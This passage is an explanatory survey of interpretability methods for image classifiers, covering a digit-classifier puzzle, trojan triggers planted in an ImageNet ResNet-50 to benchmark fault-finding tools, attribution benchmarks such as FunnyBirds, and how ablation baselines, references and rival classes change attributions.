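where $x_i$ is a pixel of the image and $c_i$ is the same pixel in the hint. If the network answers "middle" whenever $s$ falls within a certain band, the formula matches its labels for 96.2% of the images.

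This looks unlike Casper's rule, but a short calculation connects the two. If every pixel of the hint is either 0 or 1, then

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2s.$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so a band of distances corresponds to a band of scores. For a four-pixel hint with values 0, 1, 1 and 0, the hint itself has distance 0 and score 1, a blank image has distance 2 and score 0, and the negative has distance 4 and score −1. Real digits have some grey pixels, so the two rules differ slightly.

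### What the interventions added

The V and the formula show only correlations, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also changed the activations. They first set the detectors for the negative "1" to zero, but the network then classified almost every image as "outer". This attempt failed because these neurons have activations below zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero had the same effect as a detection. The researchers then used each neuron's lowest activation in the dataset as the baseline.

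With that baseline, the ablations had the effects expected from the explanation. For images closer to the negative, ablating the 31 detectors for the negative reduced the network to guessing, while ablating the 48 detectors for the "1" had little effect. The effects were reversed for images closer to the "1".

The solvers finished with causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable, because it treats them as meaning the same thing. Causal scrubbing swaps these activations between images at random and measures how much of the network's behaviour stays the same. In this case:

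- The 121 neurons that seemed to do nothing received their activations from any image at all.
- Detectors that should be inactive received activations from other images where they should be inactive.
- Detectors that should be active received activations from images with nearly the same score.

The solvers made all the swaps at once, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as the scores matched to within about 1%. Ablation had shown that each group of detectors matters, and the swaps showed that the score accounts for nearly everything the detectors pass on. If the network had also used the slant of the digit, for example, swapping activations between upright and slanted digits would have changed many more labels.

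The solvers conclude that about 6% of the network's behaviour doesn't fit their explanation. Some of that is probably due to the network's mistakes, since its answers disagreed with Casper's rule on 4.4% of the test images. Their explanation also doesn't cover how the layers before the 200 neurons build the detectors.

Casper considers this a clear success for the methods, but he regrets giving the last hint, because it allowed someone else to find the rule by experimenting on the network without looking inside. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have found the rule without the hint. That seems likely for the two groups of neurons, which the visualisations revealed, but the exact formula would have been harder to find because it uses the hint's pixels.

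The same two people also attempted a companion puzzle, a small transformer that Casper had trained to label pairs of numbers by another secret rule. They worked out how it chose its labels but argued that nobody could recover the rule from it, because it had not learned the rule. It apparently based its labels on nearby training examples. So even when researchers know the rule behind the labels, they can't assume that the network follows it.

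### Triggers planted in an ImageNet classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which Casper wrote with six others, describes a test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers planted 12 "trojans" in it. A trojan is a learned association between a trigger, such as a smiley face, and a wrong class. There were four of each kind:

| Kind of trigger | What activates it | Example | How often it works |
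|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers planted a patch or a style by altering and relabelling 1 in every 3,000 training images. For a natural feature, they only changed labels, so that some photographs containing a fork were now labelled "cicada". After two more passes through the training images, the network's accuracy on clean photographs had fallen by 2.9 percentage points. The last column of the table shows that the network learned the triggers, which nobody could assume in the transformer puzzle.

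Two of the patches and two of the styles work on only one class. A green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", but the training set also included correctly labeled images of other objects with the star. A method that looks for evidence of "orangutan" in general could easily miss the star, as it could the traffic light that changed a bee's label to "fly".

### Attribution maps given the trigger

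The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and occlusion. They made the task easy by using photographs that contained one of the planted patches. A good attribution map should highlight the patch, so they measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true location over 100 photographs. They ran the test on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patches planted.

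Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients, beat the edge detector on average, but only slightly. Some of these methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, had already failed the randomisation checks.

The measure may be slightly too strict. If the network recognises the smiley face by its eyes, a map that highlights only the eyes is correct but correlates poorly with the whole patch. Occlusion may also have had an advantage, because sliding a square over a photograph is a good way to find a compact patch. The researchers note that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

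### Synthesised images and what people saw in them

In practice, someone looking for a fault usually has no photographs that contain the trigger. The researchers therefore also tested nine methods that create or select images without them. They gave these methods only the target class and, for the four triggers tied to a single class, the starting class. Seven of the methods already existed, including four versions of feature visualisation and the feature-level adversaries that Casper's group had developed earlier. The other two were new variants, one of which, SNAFUE, looks for natural patches.

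Each of the nine methods produced ten pictures per trigger. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw its pictures for every trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people did the same with the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that people chose correctly 49% of the time with the best single method. If everyone either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. The feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation did best. The 2017 version of feature visualisation showed no convincing sign of success, and no method worked for styles. Showing people all the pictures together worked best overall, though not by a statistically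 significant margin.

One method that failed was to rank internal units and then visualise them. The researchers doubled the activation of each neuron before the last layer and visualised the ten that raised the target class's logit most. This helped less than visualising the logit itself. They suggest that many neurons together detect a trigger, and that most of the selected neurons have little to do with it.

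The choice of photographs may also have contributed. The researchers ranked the neurons on ordinary validation photographs, almost none of which contain a smiley face. A neuron that responds mainly to smiley faces would barely activate on them, and doubling an activation close to zero changes very little. The ranking could therefore miss the neuron that matters most for the trigger.

### A competition for better methods

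The competition used the same network. One task was to beat the 49%, and an entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues set the new record by modifying how adversarial patches are generated. The other task was to identify four additional natural triggers, which the organisers had kept secret. Entrants had no list of options to choose from, which made this task harder in one respect. The triggers were also weak, working on only 18–40% of photographs.

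Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One was again from Yun's team. The other, by Angus Nicolson, used TextCAVs, his adaptation of TCAV that doesn't require photographs of a concept. TextCAVs uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activations. It then lists the words to which the target class's logit is much more sensitive in the altered network than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

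The results are impressive, but both entries compared the altered network with one that had no planted triggers. Such a comparison is hard to make for a feature learned from natural photographs, because another network trained on the same pictures of woks would probably also have learned to associate woks with noodles.

Casper and colleagues report that each patch and natural feature has now been found by people using at least one of the methods. Styles are still hard to identify, either because current methods can't find them or because people can't recognise a style from pictures of it.

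### Birds with known parts

A trigger is a single feature that overrides everything else in the picture. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset in which several features together determine the class. It contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The program that draws the birds can redraw one with any part removed. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image the network wasn't trained on.

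Hesse and colleagues estimate how much a part matters by removing it and measuring how far the logit falls. They rank the five parts by this fall and compare the ranking with the one from the explanation. Another test uses two species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture. If one shares its beak and tail and the other shares its wings and feet, the map for the first species should give more weight to the beak and tail than the map for the second, and less to the wings and feet.

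The researchers tested 24 combinations of explanation methods and networks, including some vision transformers. All the combinations ranked the parts poorly. Many methods found the important areas but not their relative importance. Methods that can explain any network scored better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and their order from best to worst changed from one architecture to another.

Hesse and colleagues also tested Goyal and colleagues' method of swapping regions between photographs. Even when two birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between regions that didn't show the same part. When the birds differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75. Hesse and colleagues call such swaps meaningless, which may be too strict, because a swapped region next to the beak could still carry information about the beak.

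The birds' "true" importances are themselves estimates, made by removing one part at a time. This method can miss redundant evidence, and the dataset contains a lot of it. Nine tails and six pairs of wings give 54 combinations for 50 species. If the species are a random sample of all possible birds, about two in five have a combination of tail and wings that no other species has. A network could recognise those species without using the beak.

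Researchers still use FunnyBirds to test new attribution methods, for example in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). Newer datasets offer more control over the rule or look more natural. *FunnyNodules* (2025) contains artificial lung nodules, and researchers can choose which attributes determine the class. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses three classes, 16 visual patterns and two rules per class, so an explanation has to identify which of the two rules applies to an image.

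*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) introduces pairs of realistic images that differ in one property of a bird or in one object, such as an umbrella. If an autoencoder feature represents umbrellas, it should change when the umbrella is removed. However, the objects are removed by a generative model, which may also change other things in the image.

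### Are planted rules too easy?

One objection is that the rules researchers plant are simpler and stronger than any a network learns from photographs. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* accepts much of this, and warns that real faults may be much harder to find than planted trojans. *FunnyNodules* also warns that results on its artificial nodules don't carry over directly to real data.

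The objection is weaker if it means that planted features differ in kind from natural ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. A network learns to associate forks with cicadas in the same way it learns to associate them with food.

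A more serious concern is that planted features may be unusually strong. Khaddaj and colleagues detect triggers by assuming that the planted feature is the strongest one in the data. If that is generally true, a method could do well on these benchmarks and still miss all the subtler features. But the natural triggers are fairly weak, and two competition entries found all of the secret ones. Another team reported that maximising the target class's logit tended to show the class's ordinary features and obscure the trigger, so the planted feature was not always the most prominent one.

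The known rules are simple. A smiley face, for example, can decide the class by itself, whereas in Sharma's aircraft classifier, removing a single feature never changed the prediction. To explain a decision like the aircraft classifier's, a method has to correctly estimate how much each of many features contributed. FunnyBirds comes closest to testing this, and all the methods did poorly on it.

The known answer may also be wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that an answer derived from synthetic data may not match what an imperfectly trained network does, and recommends setting the network's weights by hand. This makes the answer certain, but a handmade network is even less like an ordinary classifier. Measuring whether the network responds to the planted feature, as with the trojans, is a reasonable compromise. This shows that the network uses the feature, but not which part of it.

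The digit puzzle shows that people can use a network's weights and activations to recover a rule they didn't choose, but not that they could do so for a ResNet-50. Rankings of methods are unreliable, since the order on FunnyBirds depended on the architecture. Visualising internal neurons failed to find triggers, but this result may not apply to noodles, which appear in many ordinary photographs of woks and would therefore affect the ranking of neurons.

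The poor results for attribution maps are harder to dismiss. The trigger was compact and visible in every test photograph, and the network demonstrably relied on it. If a map can't locate such a trigger better than an edge detector can, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler feature, such as a slight difference in fur.

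## Why is it hard to attribute a decision to one internal representation?

The researchers who planted triggers knew where in each photograph the trigger was, but its effect spreads inside the network. Every layer combines activations from neighbouring positions, so a cue in one corner can affect activations far from that corner a few layers later.

### A cue that leaves its place

Wang and Lu measured how long a cue's effect can still be removed from the place where the cue appeared. The cue was the background in Waterbirds images. For each photograph, they made a second image with the same bird in the same position but the opposite type of background. They kept a pair only if the new background lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, so the network relied on the background to some extent in every pair they kept.

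Next, they patched activations from the partner into the original. Write $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ for the activations that the original and the partner produce at layer $l$, and let the mask $M_l$ be 1 at positions that show background and 0 elsewhere. The patched layer is

$$\tilde h_l = (1-M_l)\odot h_l^+ + M_l\odot h_l^-,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The bird's positions keep their activations, and the background's positions get the partner's. The rest of the network turns this mixture into a new logit, $z_c(\tilde h_l)$. Wang and Lu did this separately at 17 points in a ResNet-50.

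They calculated two quantities at each point. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the background's positions:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_p M_l(p)\,\lVert h_l^+(p)-h_l^-(p)\rVert}{\sum_p \lVert h_l^+(p)-h_l^-(p)\rVert}.$$

Withdrawability is the share of the background's effect on the logit that the patch undoes:

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x)-z_c(\tilde h_l)}{z_c(x)-z_c(x')},$$

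where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is its partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit is 5 for the original and 2 for the partner. If patching an early layer gives 2.3, withdrawability there is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If patching a later layer gives 4.7, it is only 0.1, even though every background position now holds the partner's activations.

In 90.8% of the pairs, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three consecutive points. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in". Lock-in began at a median depth of 0.61 of the network, about the eleventh of the 17 points. They also recorded when locality fell to half its starting value or less for two consecutive points. Where both changes occurred, locality fell first in 84.7% of pairs. So there are usually some layers where the cue has spread but patching its original location still works.

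A locked-in effect can still be removed, though not from its original location, because patching every position at any layer would reproduce the partner's logit exactly. ResNet-50 averages its last convolutional output over positions and then applies a linear layer, so withdrawability at that output is exactly the share of the effect that comes from the background's positions. If it is 0.2, the other 80% comes from positions over the bird. A heat map at that output would then attribute most of the background's influence to the bird.

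That figure is surprisingly high. Wang and Lu count a position as background if at least a quarter of it shows background, so when the bird is small, only a few of the last layer's 49 positions may count as bird. The study is a recent preprint, which is one reason to want someone else to repeat it.

Its controls support the general pattern. Neither patching random positions nor using a partner with a different background of the same type reproduced it. Widening the mask delayed lock-in, but it remained common. Wang and Lu also trained a small module to fill in the activations the network would have had without the cue. In 88.2% of pairs with lock-in, this module worked best at a layer before lock-in.

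The method needs a mask of the cue, so someone has to know what the cue is and where it is. It also tracks the logit of one class, though researchers could use the logit difference in the withdrawability formula instead.

Another audit suggests that the problem extends beyond this design. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps evidence from shortcuts and from the real task in ResNets and vision transformers, across five datasets including Waterbirds. In some combinations of dataset and model, the two kinds of evidence were entangled in the same parts of the image.

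### Representing a shortcut without relying on it

Finding a cue's representation, even one spread across the network, doesn't show whether the network relies on it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this by comparing a network trained on data with a shortcut to one trained on data without the shortcut.

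Gröbner and colleagues used automated concept discovery on the first network to find recurring local patterns that might be the shortcut. They defined each pattern by examples, so they could look for the same pattern in the second network, and they found it there too. The second network still separated these patterns from others and represented them in coherent places, although using them as a shortcut would not have helped it in training.

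The patterns predicted the label when the data contained the shortcut and stopped predicting it when the data changed. When the researchers restored the shortcut, the patterns in the second network became predictive again. How well a concept predicts the label therefore depends partly on the images used to measure it. On biased test images, a network that never learned the shortcut could look much like one that had. To test reliance, the researchers weakened the image regions that carried the shortcut, which changed how much the predictions depended on it.

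Researchers could trace the patterns through most of the network. The patterns weakened only in the final stage, where pooling discards spatial detail. Wang and Lu found that local patching usually stops working much earlier. Both findings can be true because a pattern can remain detectable at its original location after that location has stopped controlling the output.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) shows that the images used to audit a network can mislead a probe. In one experiment, a timestamp was correlated with the outcome in those images, but the network did not rely on it. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the timestamp rose and fell with this correlation. A measure based on concept activation vectors, the directions used in TCAV, ranged from 0.5% to 11% across similar sets of images. The estimate from ICON, the paper's own method, stayed below 1%.

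In vision transformers, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses activations to find which concepts often appear with a class and, separately, the weights of the connections between concepts to find which ones the model relies on. Some concepts appeared often with a class but had little influence on it.

### Units that signal absence

A unit can also matter because something is missing from the photograph. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image lowers the unit's activation.

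A unit that responds to the absence of a concept needs only a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and some other source of positive activation. Researchers trained a small convolutional network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. All the images also contained red and blue pixels, in numbers that didn't depend on the class. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green.

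The usual methods miss features whose absence drives a decision. When a network tells classes apart by whether an image contains a green pixel, an attribution map for an image without one can highlight only the red and blue pixels. The images that activate the output most contain no green either, so anyone looking at them would conclude that the output detects red and blue, although those colours don't help tell the classes apart. Goyal and colleagues' method of swapping regions did pick out the green pixel, but couldn't show whether its presence or its absence mattered.

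Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. They compute the attribution map for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept is likely to appear and will have a negative attribution. They also reverse feature visualisation, searching for images that minimise a unit's activation. They use the value before the cut-off at zero because suppressed and idle units both have an activation of zero after it.

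To test this on ImageNet networks, they took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the final layer before the classifier, and pasted a small patch into a random corner. These are the average activations:

| Patch pasted in | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

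The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones did, so covering the corner can't explain the effect. Patches based on the NOT terms in Mu and Andreas's formulas had no more effect than random patches. Those terms describe where a neuron is inactive, and a neuron can be inactive somewhere without anything suppressing it.

Hesse and colleagues then looked at ResNet-50 channels that matter for particular classes. Parts of Leonbergers, a large dog breed, suppressed one channel that responds to border collies. The researchers saw this pattern in several channels and suggest that networks distinguish similar classes partly by the absence of the other class's features. Neither the example images nor the patch test, which measures activations instead of logits, shows how much these absences contribute to a choice between two breeds.

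An experiment on skin lesions gives clearer evidence that absence can affect a decision. The researchers trained a variant of ResNet-50 on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch has a large attribution for the correct class, which here is always "benign". They compared this with a penalty that also covers the patch's attribution for "malignant":

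| Penalty on the patch | Malignant lesions recognised, no patch | Malignant lesions recognised, patch added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% |
| For "benign" only | 88% | 17% |
| For both classes | 88% | 43% |

With the first penalty, the network still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. The second penalty reduced the problem, and accuracy on images without patches was 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. But adding a patch still halved the number of malignant lesions the network recognised, so the table doesn't support Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their strategy removed the bias.

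If a penalty applies only to the "benign" logit, the network can still use the same information to change the "malignant" logit. Penalising the patch's attribution for the difference between the two logits would cover both.

### Two units, either of which is enough

Units can also mask each other's importance. In the earlier example of two noodle channels, removing one changed the logit difference, but in deeper networks, removing a unit may leave even that unchanged.

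Suppose two noodle detectors each have an activation of 1, and a later part of the network adds their activations but caps the total at 1. Removing either detector leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating one detector at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. The gradient of the output with respect to each detector would also be zero, because the uncapped total is 2 and small changes to either activation leave it above the cap.

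This is the reverse of the toy unit that subtracted 3 from the sum of two activations, where removing either input lowered the output to zero:

| Inputs left on | Output if both are needed | Output if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Ablating both detectors together reveals their joint effect, but researchers first have to guess which units to group. A layer with 2,048 channels has about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search to units that tend to be active on the same images, but this can miss units that have the same effect on the output and respond to different things.

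Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, don't require such a guess. They come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among players. If $V(S)$ is the network's score when only the units in the set $S$ are on, unit $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a random order of all the units and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in that order. Each noodle detector adds 1 to the output if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets 0.5.

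In the toy case where both inputs are needed, each input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is also 0.5. Shapley values therefore reveal redundant units but don't separate them from units that work only together. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) measures necessity and sufficiency separately. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing a feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a missing feature would change it. Each noodle detector is sufficient but not necessary, while each input in the other toy case is necessary but not sufficient.

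Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network with every possible subset of its units. That is infeasible for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, so Ghorbani and Zou (2020) approximated the values in *Neuron Shapley*. They removed filters one at a time in random orders, stopped each run once the network's performance had collapsed, and concentrated further sampling on filters that might still belong in the top 100. On a smaller network, concentrating the sampling cut the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 each to fewer than 10,000.

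Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so the method does find filters that matter to the network as a whole. Since $V$ can be any score, researchers could also use the average logit difference between "wok" and "frying pan" on photographs of both.

Even Shapley values may undervalue redundant units in a large network. Suppose a network stops working once a tenth of its filters are removed. A filter with no substitute gets credit whenever it is in that first tenth, which happens in 1 in 10 removal orders. One of two interchangeable filters gets credit only if both are in the first tenth and it is removed second, which happens in about 1 in 200. Its value would then be about a twentieth of the irreplaceable filter's, instead of half.

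### What to put in place of a removed unit

Computing Shapley values also requires running the network with many units switched off at once, so researchers must choose what value counts as "off". Setting a channel to zero is the simplest choice, but the later layers may never have received a zero from that channel during training. Any damage could then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of what the channel represents. In Casper's digit puzzle, setting values to zero had the opposite of the intended effect.

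Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation, which replaces a channel's output with its average and so preserves the average signal that the next layer receives. But the channel may never actually produce that average. If a channel outputs 3 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.3, and a later unit may respond as if the channel had faintly detected something.

Patching from a matched image, as Wang and Lu did, avoids both problems, but the combination of activations can still be unusual. Halfway through the network, the positions over the bird already contain information about water, while the patched positions around them come from an image of land. An ordinary photograph would never produce this mixture. Patching from the matched image with a different background of the same type is a useful control, because it also combines activations from two images but doesn't switch between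 water and land.

### The reference and the rival

Suppose researchers agree to use real activations from another image. They still have to choose the image. In the fictional network, each unit's contribution relative to a reference is its weight difference times the difference between its two activations. The noodle photograph has activations of 2 for noodles, 3 for the metal pan and 1 for the long handle. Compare it with an empty frying pan, which gives 0, 3 and 2, and with a frying pan full of noodles, which gives 2, 3 and 2:

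| Reference | Noodles | Metal pan | Long handle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units at zero | +1.2 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Empty frying pan | +1.2 | 0 | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| Frying pan full of noodles | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

All three rows are correct. Noodles are the main reason the network favours "wok" more strongly for this photograph than for the empty frying pan, but they contribute nothing to the difference between this photograph and the full frying pan. The long handle counts against "wok", but it is less prominent here than in either picture of a frying pan, so its contribution becomes positive when either is the reference.

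The reference also determines whether a missing feature can count as evidence. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that if the reference is zero, a unit with an activation of zero always has a Shapley value of zero. The handle unit would therefore contribute nothing for a photograph of a wok with no handle. If the reference were instead a typical activation of 1, the unit would contribute −0.7 × (0 − 1) = +0.7, so the missing handle would count toward the answer "wok".

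Real measurements vary with the reference too. Wang and Lu repeated their test with partner backgrounds chosen at random instead of from the opposite type. Across 2,312 pairs, the two versions gave similar rankings of lock-in depth (correlation 0.79), but the depths differed by more than a tenth of the network in about 40% of pairs. Changing the partners therefore often noticeably changes the layer at which the background's effect appears to become hard to remove.

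Changing the rival class has an equally large effect, because it changes which weights are compared. Suppose the fictional network also has a class "plate", with weights of 0.9 for noodles, 0.1 for a metal pan and 0.1 for a long handle. For the same photograph and a reference of zero, "wok" leads "plate" by 2.2. The metal pan contributes 2.1, the handle 0.1 and the noodles nothing. The activations haven't changed, but the metal-pan unit, which was irrelevant to the choice between "wok" and "frying pan", now accounts for almost all of the decision.
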